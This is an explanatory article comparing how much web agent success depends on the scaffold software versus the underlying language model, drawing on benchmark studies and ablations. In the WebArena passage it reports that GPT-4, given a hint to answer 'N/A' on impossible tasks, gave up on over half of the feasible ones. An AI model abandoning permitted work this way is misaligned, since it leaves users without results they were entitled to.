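# Scaffold or Model: What Determines How Well Web Agents Perform

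## What a web agent is and what surrounds its model

A web agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task on websites by repeatedly reading a page and choosing an action. People use web agents for repetitive browser work such as filling in forms, ordering goods and looking up prices. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) lists several that are already products, including ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent mode that OpenAI launched in October 2025, and Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that works inside the user's existing browser sessions.

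A language model takes in text, and often images, and returns text, so it cannot do any of this alone. Other software has to open the browser, convert the page into something the model can read, turn the reply into a click or a keystroke, and determine how much of the earlier steps the model receives again. That software is the scaffold, which many sources call a harness. When an agent orders the wrong laptop, the fault may lie in the model or in the scaffold, and the user cannot easily tell which. Developers disagree about which of the two has more effect on how often web agents succeed.

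### One task, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks an agent to request a refund for a broken kettle. The refund form requires an order number that appears only on the customer's order page. WebArena, a widely used benchmark, contains a group of tasks much like this one, and *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives them as an example of work that needs information from one page on another.

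The scaffold opens the shop's homepage and assembles the model's first input. In the text agents from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), this input contains the commands the model may use, some rules, the user's objective, the page's address, the open tabs, the previous action and an outline of the page in which every element has a number. One line of the outline might read `[1312] link 'My Account'`. The model returns a sentence or two of reasoning and one command, `click [1312]`. The scaffold extracts the command from the reply, finds element 1312 and makes the browser click on it, which loads the account page.

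For the second step, the scaffold builds a new input with the same instructions and objective, but with an outline of the account page in place of the homepage. The model retains nothing from its first call, so any earlier information it needs must be in the new input. The outline lists past orders, including the line `[208] StaticText 'Order 000170, electric kettle, $34.99'`. The page has no field for the order number, so the model returns `click [95]`, the link to the refund form.

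The third step is where simple agents get into trouble. The form has a box for the order number, and nothing on this page gives the number. The first WebArena agents received only the current page, the objective and the previous action, and none of these would contain "000170". Such an agent has to go back and look again, or it types a number it has made up. If the scaffold also supplies earlier pages, or notes that the model wrote about them, the model can return `type [412] [000170] [0]`. (The final 0 stops the scaffold from pressing Enter after typing, which it otherwise does, and which here might send off a half-finished form.)

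In the fourth step, the model returns `click [415]` to submit the form, and when the confirmation page appears, the model ends the task with a `stop` command. The scaffold can also end the task. Zhou and colleagues limited each run to 30 steps and stopped it early if the model repeated one action more than three times on the same page or produced three invalid actions in a row.

### The formal version

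Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) uses s for the state of the website, which covers everything in its databases and on its pages. The agent receives only an observation o = Ω(s), such as the page now open. An action a moves the site to a new state P(s, a), and when the run ends a reward records success or failure. The order number in the third step is still part of the state but is no longer in the observation.

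Yang and colleagues add the scaffold to this picture with one equation:

π( g(aₜ) | hₜ ) = π_LLM( aₜ | f(hₜ) )

Here hₜ is the history of all observations up to step t, and aₜ is the text the model writes. The right side is the probability that the model writes aₜ after reading f(hₜ), the scaffold's rewritten version of the history. The left side is the probability that the agent as a whole executes g(aₜ), the command the scaffold makes from the model's text. If several texts lead to the same command, their probabilities are added. Both f and g are fixed rules with no model inside them, so two agents of this kind that share a model can differ only in f and g.

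The format of the page is part of f, and so is within-task memory, which is whatever the scaffold carries from earlier steps into later inputs. Designs differ widely in what they keep. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the three latest observations and every earlier thought and action. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) keeps the latest page and the model's earlier replies. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), the model writes a summary of each page and a plan, and the scaffold stores those and drops the page. With that last design, the kettle's order number survives only if the model copied it into its summary.

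The permitted actions belong to g, along with grounding, the step that turns the action the model names into an operation on the right element or point of the page. WebArena accepts a dozen commands, and the WebVoyager agent accepts seven. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark along with BrowserGym, browser software that can let the model write arbitrary Python code. Grounding can use element numbers, as in the refund example, or screen coordinates, and either can fail. Enomoto and colleagues logged, among other errors, commands naming elements that did not exist and clicks that landed on something overlapping the target. The functions f and g overlap slightly because the model reads the list of permitted commands, so shortening the list changes both.

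Some scaffolds do things that the equation leaves out. Yang and colleagues name search, where a control program tries several actions and backs out of the bad ones, and the use of additional models to judge, criticise or assist the main one. The equation also leaves out retries. When Drouin and colleagues' scaffold could not parse a reply, it sent the error back to the model and requested a new reply, up to four times. These features are still part of the scaffold, but they require extra model calls, so any comparison between such an agent and a plain one partly reflects how much computing each used.

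### One page in three formats

Here is the box for the order number and the button below it, in simplified HTML, the markup code from which browsers build pages:

```
<div class="field required">
  <label for="order-id"><span>Order number</span></label>
  <div class="control">
    <input type="text" id="order-id" aria-required="true">
  </div>
</div>
<button type="submit" class="primary"><span>Submit</span></button>
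```

The accessibility tree, a compact outline of elements and labels that browsers build for assistive software such as screen readers, reduces this to two lines:

```
[412] textbox 'Order number' required: True
[415] button 'Submit'
```

A screenshot of the same fragment shows the words "Order number" with an asterisk, an empty white box under them and a coloured button marked "Submit". It contains no element numbers, so the model has to specify a point on the image, such as 512 pixels across and 430 down.

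Real pages are much longer than this. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, shows a single text field in an online form that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of accessibility tree. On WorkArena, Enomoto and colleagues measured an average input of 56,653 tokens per step with HTML and 6,720 with the accessibility tree (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). On WebArena, where pages are shorter, Yang and colleagues counted about 2,200 tokens per step when the agent saw only the visible part of the page as a tree, and about 3,400 when it got the full page.

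The number of tokens a screenshot uses depends on its size in pixels, regardless of how much is on the page. Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28×28 pixels. On its standard tier, it shrinks a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1456×819, which takes 52 × 30 patches, or 1,560 tokens. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for a 1024×1024 image. In Enomoto and colleagues' runs, adding a screenshot to the tree used only about 700 more tokens.

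Each format also leaves out information. A screenshot ends at the edge of the window, so an agent that works from images may have to scroll to find a button that a text agent already has in its input, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out. The tree depends on developers labelling their buttons, and Vardanyan finds that they often don't. It also may not show that a dialog box is covering the target element. Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their content on a single canvas, with no separate elements for a tree to list. Many scaffolds therefore mix formats. He et al. drew numbered boxes around the clickable elements in each screenshot, so that the model could answer with a number instead of a position. Vardanyan reports that on a calendar with hundreds of small cells, such labels overlap and become unreadable.

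The term "accessibility tree" covers several formats. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compares a "rich" tree, which includes properties such as whether a button opens a menu, with a "simple" tree that omits them. BrowserGym deletes containers that have no label, which, according to *Region4Web* (2026), flattens grouped content into one long list. Two papers may therefore both report that their agent read the accessibility tree, even though their models would have received rather different versions of the same page.

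### The benchmarks and how they decide success

Most of the evidence comes from four benchmarks. WebArena runs on private copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration system, with a map and Wikipedia as aids. Zhou and colleagues host everything themselves, so they can reset the sites to the same starting state. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are sentences with blanks for different names or products. Where a task asks for an answer, the checker compares the agent's reply with a stored one by requiring an exact match, looking for required words, or having GPT-4 judge whether the two mean the same. Where a task changes something, a program inspects the site afterwards, regardless of the route the agent took. If the user wanted a question posted in the New York forum, for example, the program opens the newest post and checks which forum it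 is in and what it says. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct reply is "N/A". Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks. The best agent in the original paper, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the full set.

A program that checks answers is consistent, but it can repeat the same mistake. *WebChoreArena* (2025) notes that vague instructions and unclear answer formats make WebArena's checker reject reasonable answers. Yang and colleagues found and corrected errors in the checkers, and *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an evaluation in which five GPT-4.1 judges vote on the agent's output. WebArena scores from different papers are therefore not always produced by the same evaluation method.

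WorkArena tests office work on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for things such as IT requests and staff records. It has 19,912 tasks of 33 types, including sorting lists, filling in forms, ordering from a catalogue and reading charts. Researchers usually run a sample, and Enomoto and colleagues ran ten tasks of each type. A program again checks the results, by querying the database for a new record, inspecting the state of the page for a sorted list, or checking the reply to a question. Each page contains between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens of HTML, even after basic cleaning. But Drouin and colleagues say that most of the tasks need no movement between pages, so WorkArena requires little of an agent's memory.

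He and colleagues used the name WebVoyager for both their agent and their benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. Live sites change, and only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed answer. Each run is therefore judged either by people, who see its screenshots and actions, or by the model GPT-4V, which sees the screenshots and the final reply. The human and GPT-4V judgments agreed in 85.3% of cases. The tasks are fairly easy. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a crude agent that types a query into Google and opens a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

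Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web as a harder replacement, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They grade difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, which is at most five for the 83 easy tasks and at least eleven for the 74 hard ones. Their crude search agent solves 22% of a sample of these tasks. At least two people label each run, and a third settles disagreements. As a cheaper way to score runs, they offer WebJudge, in which a model lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge agrees with human labelers about 85% of the time.

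### The question

Comparing how much the scaffold and the model each affect the success rate requires changing one at a time and keeping everything else fixed, including the tasks and the judge. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that Browser Use, an open-source agent, reports about 90% on WebVoyager but scored 30% on Online-Mind2Web. A gap that large could obscure most differences between agents.

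Two small experiments show what an answer to the scaffold-or-model question looks like. Zhou and colleagues ran the first, and Yuan and colleagues ran the second, testing agents on 934 computer-generated tasks. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | With the "impossible task" hint | GPT-3.5: 8.75 | GPT-4: 11.70 |
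| WebArena | Without the hint | GPT-3.5: 6.16 | GPT-4: 14.41 |
| WebForge-Bench | Page structure and screenshot | Gemini 3 Flash: 67.1 | Gemini 3 Pro: 75.9 |
| WebForge-Bench | Page structure only | Gemini 3 Flash: 51.2 | Gemini 3 Pro: 59.2 |

The hint in the WebArena rows is a single sentence telling the model to answer "N/A" if it believes the task is impossible. GPT-4 applied it too readily and gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks, so removing the hint raised its score by 2.7 points. Removing it lowered GPT-3.5's score by 2.6 points. With 812 tasks and scores this low, each score has a sampling error of about one point, so the shifts are modest evidence. Still, they run in opposite directions, and GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was 3 points with the hint and 8 without it.

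In the WebForge rows, removing the screenshot lowered either Gemini model's score by about 16 points, and replacing Pro with Flash lowered it by 8 or 9 points with or without the screenshot, so the two changes hardly affect each other. On those numbers, the scaffold matters about twice as much as the model. But Pro and Flash are similar models, and the model matters far more when the comparison is with Qwen3-Omni-30B, a much weaker open model that scored 12.7% with the screenshot, 63 points below Gemini 3 Pro. Whether the scaffold or the model matters more therefore depends on how much the models differ and how much the scaffolds differ. A one-sentence difference in instructions, for example, is a much smaller scaffold change than removing the screenshot.

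## The case that the scaffold matters more

The best evidence for this position comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, on WebArena's 812 tasks with two scaffolds. The model completed 16.5% of the tasks with the original WebArena agent and 43.1% with their own scaffold, AgentOccam.

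AgentOccam changes only f and g, the fixed rules that prepare the model's input and interpret its reply. It uses neither search nor a second model. SteP, an earlier and more elaborate agent with 14 strategies handwritten for WebArena, did worse, reaching 33.3% when Yang and colleagues reran it with GPT-4 Turbo. Adding SteP's strategies to AgentOccam lowered its score to 41.1%. One strategy was to open the alphabetical list of forums, and on one task the model kept leaving the right forum to do so. Adding a judge instead, a second GPT-4 Turbo call that picked the best of several proposed actions, raised AgentOccam's score to 45.7%, a small gain compared with the 26.6 points from changing f and g.

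### From 16.5% to 43.1%

Yang and colleagues made five changes to the original agent, one on top of another, and ran all the tasks after each.

| Scaffold | Success rate (%) | Observation tokens per step | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WebArena agent | 16.5 | 2,210 | 6.2 |
| + fewer actions | 25.9 | 1,652 | 13.3 |
| + no scrolling | 31.7 | 3,376 | 12.7 |
| + simplified page text | 37.1 | 2,891 | 12.0 |
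| + selective history | 38.2 | 3,051 | 8.6 |
| + planning actions | 43.1 | 2,931 | 9.0 |

The first change shortened the list of commands by removing hovering, key combinations, tab switching, jumping to a web address and others, on the grounds that language models often misuse them. The original agent had jumped to an address 511 times and hovered 126 times. With the shorter list, clicks rose from 2,328 to 7,119 and typing commands from 1,024 to 2,531. The success rate rose on all five sites and fell only on the 48 tasks that involve more than one site, from 16.7% to 12.5%, a loss of two tasks.

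The second change removed the scroll command and gave the model the whole page at once. The agent had tended to scroll when it found no better action, which used up its steps. Tokens per step doubled. Success rose from 33.0% to 52.8% on the discussion forum and from 24.4% to 35.0% on the code-hosting site, but fell by two points on the map.

The scaffold then simplified the page text to remove some of the added bulk. Where the outline listed a piece of text and a link with the same label, such as "My Account", the scaffold merged them into one line. It also rewrote tables more compactly. The agent's success rate rose by almost 10 points on the shop and 12 on the shop's administration system, but fell from 35.0% to 26.7% on the code-hosting site, a loss of about 15 tasks. Yang and colleagues explain that the agent sometimes overlooked simpler solutions there.

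The fourth change, selective history, has the model list the page elements that matter at each step. The scaffold keeps those elements, along with their neighbours in the page outline, and shows them again at later steps. The agent repeated itself less and needed 8.6 steps per task instead of 12.0. But the success rate rose by only 1.1 points, which is within the sampling error for 812 tasks, and it fell from 57.5% to 51.9% on the forum and from 35.8% to 33.7% on the shop.

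The last change added two planning commands: `branch`, which opens a subplan, and `prune`, which abandons a plan and returns to an earlier one. When a new subplan starts, the scaffold drops the pages that belonged to earlier plans. The overall score rose by 4.9 points, although the score on map tasks fell from 50.5% to 46.8%. The model used the two commands only 81 times in 812 tasks, so they may not account for all of the 40 additional successes. It also went back to the previous page 339 times, up from 94, and some of the gain may come from that or from chance.

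On tasks that span several sites, the finished AgentOccam scored 14.6%, one task fewer than the agent it started from.

### How much each change contributed

A series like this is an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component, holds the rest fixed and measures the change. The "fewer actions" row doesn't quite fit, because Yang and colleagues added commands as well as removing them. They added `note`, which records a fact for later, `go_home`, which opens the page listing all the sites, and `stop`, which ends the task with an answer. The original agent's code already accepted `stop`, but its official list lacked the command. They also reduced choosing from a drop-down menu to a single click.

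Steps per task more than doubled in the same row, from 6.2 to 13.3. The agent also gained new commands when it lost others, so removal alone did not produce the gain of 9.4 points. Measuring the effect of removal would require another run with the short list, none of the new commands and, ideally, the same number of steps.

With its longer runs, the finished AgentOccam also gave the model about 26,400 tokens of observations per task, compared with about 13,700 for the original agent (steps multiplied by tokens per step). AgentOccam also prompts the model to summarise its history and describe the page before choosing an action, and the ablation has no separate row for that. These are all features of the scaffold, so they do not weaken the claim that the scaffold raised the score, but they make it harder to say which part of the scaffold did so.

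The order of the changes also affects how much credit each one gets, though not the total gain of 26.6 points. Simplifying the text added 5.4 points, but the change before it had doubled the amount of text. The original agent received shorter pages with less to simplify, so the gain there might have been smaller. Turning each of the five changes on or off gives 32 possible scaffolds, and the series covers six of them.

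Easier marking does not explain the total either. Yang and colleagues evaluated the original agent, SteP and AgentOccam with the same corrected checkers, and AgentOccam still led when they counted every task with a changed checker as a failure. They also repaired the code that carries out clicks and typing, and say that the agents ran in identical web environments.

### Other models and other scaffolds

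To check whether the result was specific to one model, Yang and colleagues repeated the series with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 190 tasks, one from each group of similar tasks. Every change raised Gemini's overall score, which rose from 11.6% to 33.7%. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 14.2% to 44.2% on the same tasks.

GPT-4 Turbo benefited more than Gemini, however. Planning commands added 7.4 points for GPT-4 Turbo and only 1.6 for Gemini, even though Gemini used them 102 times and GPT-4 Turbo 15 times. By the end, GPT-4 Turbo's lead had grown from 2.6 points to 10.5. One possible reason is that AgentOccam was built with GPT-4 Turbo and fitted to that model's behavior.

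A more recent experiment favours the scaffold by a wider margin. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) tested the open model GLM-4-32B on 165 WebArena tasks. The model completed 19.4% of them in GenericAgent, the minimal scaffold that comes with BrowserGym, and 58.8% in the paper's own scaffold. That scaffold divides each page into sections with one-sentence summaries, and the model reads in full only the sections it selects. The scaffold also explores each website before the first task and handles searches, menus and forms as single actions. Replacing GLM-4-32B with the much stronger GPT-5 inside this scaffold added 9.9 points, a quarter of the 39.4 points gained by changing the scaffold.

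Hwang and colleagues conclude that current models already have enough ability for many common web tasks and lack only the right scaffold. But their own results also depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini scored 46.7% in the same scaffold, so scores across the three models spanned 22 points. On WorkArena, the better model made up for the plainer scaffold, as GPT-5 scored 79.1% in the minimal scaffold and GLM-4-32B scored 70.9% in WebChallenger.

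A scaffold's measured gain also depends on the baseline. AgentOccam and WebChallenger both have their largest leads over minimal agents. When Yang and colleagues compared AgentOccam with Agent-E, another purpose-built web agent, on 129 WebVoyager tasks with fixed answers, AgentOccam scored 54.3% and Agent-E 51.9%, a difference of three tasks. A developer choosing between two well-made scaffolds should therefore expect a smaller gain than the headline figures suggest.

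Two other sources also support this view, though their comparisons are less controlled. *WEBSERV* (2025) reports that redesigned observations and actions raised the scores of GPT-4o, o3 and Llama-3.1-8B on WebArena tasks, so the benefit extends to more than one kind of model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists published WebArena scores for GPT-4o that range from 19.2% to 54.6% across named scaffolds. As the survey notes, those agents also differ in prompts, retries and search budgets, and the scores come from separate studies. Its "model only" scores also need care, because the 16.5% listed for GPT-4 Turbo matches the score of the original WebArena agent in AgentOccam's comparison, and that agent has a scaffold.

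### The Binding Constraint Thesis

These experiments each concern one or two scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, that scores often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model when the tasks are long and the models are similar in capability. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis, after the economics term for the limit that holds back output.

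The thesis is limited to long tasks and similar models. Long tasks need several steps of tool use, recovery from errors and management of what the model has in its input. Models are similar if their capabilities are close enough that the choice of model would not dominate regardless of the scaffold. A comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini could fall outside the thesis, and so could a task of one or two clicks. The second condition makes the thesis hard to refute, because one can always explain a contrary result by saying that the models were not similar enough. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of similarity is informal and relies on leaderboard scores that themselves depend on scaffolds.

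Their theoretical argument comes from control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves, as a thermostat does. The agent's state at step t, written s_t, is everything it has accumulated so far, including its history and any stored notes. The model receives only c(s_t), the part of the state that the scaffold selects as input. The scaffold then builds the next state, s_{t+1}, from the model's action and its result. Since the model keeps nothing between calls, it can correct an earlier mistake only if the scaffold includes some sign of the mistake in that input.

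Zhang and colleagues name three quantities on which they think success in long tasks depends:

- Stability: a run is stable if, on average, a step does not take it further from the goal. With V(s) as the distance between a state and the goal, this means E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t] ≤ V(s_t) at every step.
- Context drift: the distance between the current content of the model's input and its content at the start, when it was all about the task.
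- Control lag: the number of steps between the scaffold's detection of an error and the arrival of a corrective signal in the model's input.

Suppose that, in the kettle refund, the click on "Submit" fails because a cookie notice covers the button. If the scaffold includes the browser's error message in the next input, the model learns of the failure one step later and can close the notice. If the scaffold only writes the error to a log file, the model never sees it and may end the task as though the refund had gone through. A better model would not help much if the page looked the same whether the click worked or failed.

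Zhang and colleagues argue that all three quantities are properties of the scaffold. They say a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the system responds better to mistakes only when someone improves the scaffold.

### Splitting the variance

To test the thesis, one has to divide the variation in scores between the model and the scaffold. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in scaffold H. Any such score can be written as a sum:

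B(M, H) = μ + α_M + β_H + γ_MH

Here μ is the average of all the scores, α_M is how far model M's average lies above or below μ, and β_H is the same for scaffold H. The last term, γ_MH, is whatever remains. It is the interaction, the part of the score that depends on the particular pairing. When every model runs in every scaffold, the variance splits in the same way:

Var(B) = Var(α) + Var(β) + Var(γ)

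AgentOccam's results on the 190 tasks provide a worked example. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Original WebArena agent | AgentOccam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.6 | 33.7 | 22.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.2 | 44.2 | 29.20 |
| Average | 12.90 | 38.95 | 25.93 |

The main effect of the model is the average change from switching models, which is 29.20 − 22.65 = 6.55 points. The main effect of the scaffold is 38.95 − 12.90 = 26.05 points. Each α is half the model effect, about 3.3 points above or below the overall average, and each β is half the scaffold effect, about 13.0 points above or below it.

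If the model and scaffold effects just added up, GPT-4 Turbo in AgentOccam would score 25.9 + 3.3 + 13.0 = 42.2%. It actually scored 44.2%, so the interaction γ is 2.0 points for that pair. In the other three cells, γ is also 2.0 points, either positive or negative. Squaring the three terms gives variances of 10.7 for the model, 169.7 for the scaffold and 3.9 for the interaction. The scaffold accounts for 92% of the total variance, the model for 6% and the interaction for 2%.

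The same two models can also be compared on the same tasks using AgentOccam and the version that lacks only the planning commands. The scores are 32.1% and 33.7% for Gemini, and 36.8% and 44.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. The model now accounts for 67% of the variance, the scaffold for 23% and the interaction for 10%. The answer reverses because these two scaffolds are much more alike.

The result can also depend on how one counts the interaction. In their thesis, Zhang and colleagues compare the model's term with the other two terms together, which counts the interaction toward the scaffold. But the interaction arises from pairing a model with a scaffold, so one could just as well count it toward the model.

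Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use a more even-handed measure in their experiment. They calculate the variance across scaffolds for each model and average it over the models. They then calculate the variance across models for each scaffold, average it over the scaffolds, and divide the first average by the second. They prove that the interaction between scaffold and model enters both averages equally, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the scaffold's main effect has a larger variance than the model's. In the first AgentOccam example, the averages are 173.6 and 14.6, and the ratio is about 12.

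### The controlled experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in Python software and hidden tests check the repair. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their scores on a coding leaderboard were nearly equal, between 44.6 and 45.4. They ran every combination twice, with the same tasks in the same order and a limit of 50 steps.

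The minimal scaffold adds every earlier step to the model's input, offers all the tools with long descriptions and does nothing when a tool fails. The improved scaffold summarises older steps, retrieves the relevant ones, offers fewer tools, returns clear error messages and retries failed calls. The full scaffold also has the model check its work at each step, monitors for loops and contradictions, and can return to an earlier state. The table shows the average success rate over the two runs, in per cent.

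| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The average variance across scaffolds was 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the average variance across models of 2.37. In the same table, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation, the model for 3% and their interaction for 9%. The full scaffold also used fewer tokens than the minimal one, about 82 million compared with 109 million across all three models, so heavier use of the models does not explain the gain.

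The result is clear for these nine combinations, but the design favoured it. The researchers deliberately chose similar models and very different scaffolds. The minimal scaffold doesn't retry a failed tool call and accepts an empty repair, which few developers would want in a product. A grid with three finished commercial scaffolds might give a much lower ratio. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the scaffold can dominate under controlled conditions, not that 7.8 holds generally.

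They also count six changes of rank out of nine possible ones as evidence that a model's place on a leaderboard depends on the scaffold. Some of these changes involve very small differences in score. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 account for two of the six, because Kimi leads by half a point (one success in 200 attempts) in the improved scaffold and trails in the other two. Models that are nearly tied can easily swap places, whether or not the scaffold suits one of them better.

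Zhang and colleagues designed the scaffolds to differ in the three quantities from control theory (stability, drift and lag), but did not estimate any of them in the experiment. They also have not run a test they describe, in which small disturbances to the scaffold's inputs should cause large changes in the results. The experiment therefore supports the claim about variance much more than the explanation for it.

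None of their evidence comes from WebArena, WorkArena, WebVoyager or Online-Mind2Web. The controlled experiment and most of the leaderboard evidence are about coding. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. Other examples come from Terminal-Bench, where agents work on a command line.

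Some of this probably carries over to the web. Like AgentOccam, the improved scaffold has fewer tools and a shorter, more relevant input than the minimal one. The full scaffold's further gain is less likely to carry over. Judging by the logs, most of it came from catching incomplete fixes and changes that broke working code, which a coding agent can often do by running tests. A web agent that has submitted a refund form can usually check only the next page to see whether it worked.

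### Does control of the input mean more of the variance?

Zhang and colleagues are right that the scaffold controls what the model sees, but this doesn't show that the scaffold explains more of the variance in scores than the model does. If every developer used the same scaffold, it would still control what the model sees, but it would explain none of the variance because it wouldn't differ between agents.

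Because the scaffold controls the input, it can make a task impossible. In the kettle refund, a strong model and a weak one both fail if the order number is missing from the input. Supplying the number removes that obstacle for both, but one model may still type it into the wrong box while another gets it right. The scaffold's control over the input does not determine which model succeeds at that step.

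The argument from control theory also overstates the scaffold's role. Control lag, as defined, depends only on the scaffold, but stability also depends on the model, because the model chooses the action that affects the distance to the goal at the next step. In the same scaffold, one model may close the cookie notice while another clicks "Submit" ten more times. Control engineers normally use "controller" to mean whatever turns measurements into actions, which in a web agent is largely the model. Calling the scaffold the controller makes the conclusion seem better supported than it is.

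Wang and colleagues give an example of a component that an agent needs but that explains little of the variance between scaffolds. They tested agents on browser tasks in hospital administration, such as resolving a rejected insurance claim across three web applications. In an experimental scaffold with a limit of 65,536 input tokens, the open model Qwen3.6-35B completed 44% of the 24 tasks. When they switched off the summarising of older steps, the history overflowed the limit in 67 of 72 runs, and the success rate fell by 39 points. But when they ran five released scaffolds with the models' full input limits, which are two to four times as large, summarising took place in only 2 to 5% of runs, so it could hardly explain much of the difference between those scaffolds.

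With five open models in those five scaffolds, the model accounted for 73% of the variance on the browser tasks, the scaffold for 9.5% and the interaction for 9.4%. Variation between repeated runs accounted for the rest. The ratio was 0.23, compared with 7.8 in the coding experiment. This rules out the claim that the scaffold matters more whichever models one compares, but it does not refute the narrower Binding Constraint Thesis, because the models differed widely. In the Claude Code scaffold, for instance, Qwen3.6-35B completed 47% of the browser tasks and Gemma4-26B completed 10%.

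Studies across many kinds of task have also found that the model matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that the range across models is 5.2 times as large as the range across scaffolds, and *General Agent Evaluation* reaches the same conclusion.

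## The case that the model matters more

Many scaffold features compensate for faults in models, such as scrolling without purpose, clicking in the wrong place or writing invalid commands. Developers can train models to avoid these faults, and a model without them would gain little from AgentOccam's ban on scrolling, WebVoyager's numbered boxes or the retries in Drouin and colleagues' scaffold.

Companies that make browser software for agents describe the effect of better models similarly. Browser Use, which makes the open-source agent of the same name, tried Claude Fable on complex browser tasks. It wrote that agents often fail by clicking the wrong result, missing a condition, losing a page or answering too early, and that better models make these mistakes less often. Raman, in *Claude Fable 5 Is the New SOTA Browser Agent*, reports that Fable 5 scored 80% on the open-source Browser Agent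 Benchmark, 12 points more than GPT-5.5. He infers from the score that the model took fewer and better-aimed actions, but gives no count of them.

The argument that the model matters more applies to only part of what a scaffold does. If the scaffold leaves the kettle's order number out of the input, no amount of training can supply it. The defensible claim is that once a scaffold provides the necessary information and actions, the model matters more than any further refinement of the scaffold. If so, swapping one reasonably complete scaffold for another should change scores less than swapping models, and training should raise a model's score even when the scaffold stays the same.

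### The 85-fold figure

The most striking evidence in favour of the model comes from *General Agent Evaluation*, a 2026 study from IBM. In the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, the choice of model accounts for 85 times as much variance as the choice of agent architecture, meaning the way an agent lets the model act. The study compares five agents with different architectures. Some make structured calls to tools or connect to them through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), while others write and run code or type commands into a terminal. Agents usually have to be adapted to each benchmark by hand, so the researchers built software that translates between any benchmark and any agent. They then ran each agent with each of three models on each of six benchmarks, for 90 combinations.

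The models' averages are comparable because the grid is complete, so each average covers the same architectures and benchmarks. If the 85 is the variance of the models' averages divided by the variance of the architectures' averages, then the standard deviation of the models' averages was about nine times as large (the square root of 85 is 9.2).

Yet changing the architecture moved a single model's score by up to 11 points. Both findings can be true, because an architecture can help some models and hurt others, and these effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose model A scores 70% in one architecture and 60% in another, while model B scores 40% and 50%. Both architectures average 55%, so architecture has no main effect, even though switching it moved each model by 10 points. By Wang and colleagues' ratio, which counts the interaction on both sides, the model's variance in this example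 would be only five times the architecture's. A ratio of main effects is useful for finding the best architecture for models in general, but the 11-point change matters more to a developer who has already chosen a model.

The later version of *General Agent Evaluation*, for ICML 2026, tests five models, which brings the number of combinations to 150. Its abstract still concludes that the choice of model "dominates overall performance", but no longer gives the 85-fold figure. Changing the architecture while keeping the model fixed now changes the score by at most 12 points. The two open-weight models consistently collapse in certain architectures or on certain benchmarks, while the leading closed models do not. The 85-fold figure therefore applies to one set of three models, and there is no reason to expect it with others.

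The study also has little to do with operating web pages. Its benchmarks cover software engineering, customer service, deep research and personal assistance, where agents search and call tools but seldom have to find a button on a crowded page. A scaffold has fewer chances to go wrong with a short, tidy tool result than with 50,000 tokens of HTML. None of the agents were customised for a particular domain either, so the grid contains nothing like the difference between the original WebArena agent and AgentOccam. In Wang and colleagues' hospital tasks, which did take place in a browser, the model also mattered more than the scaffold, but by a factor of about eight.

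### Six agents and human judges

Early evidence specific to web pages comes from Xue and colleagues, who in 2025 had people judge six agents on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. Each task started on a specified website, and the agents were prompted not to use Google. Steel.dev, which lists published results, names GPT-4o as the model in three of the agents.

| Agent | Model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
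| Agent-E | GPT-4o | 28.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0 |
| Browser Use | GPT-4o | 30.0 |
| SeeAct | GPT-4o | 30.7 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3 |
| Operator | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 61.3 |

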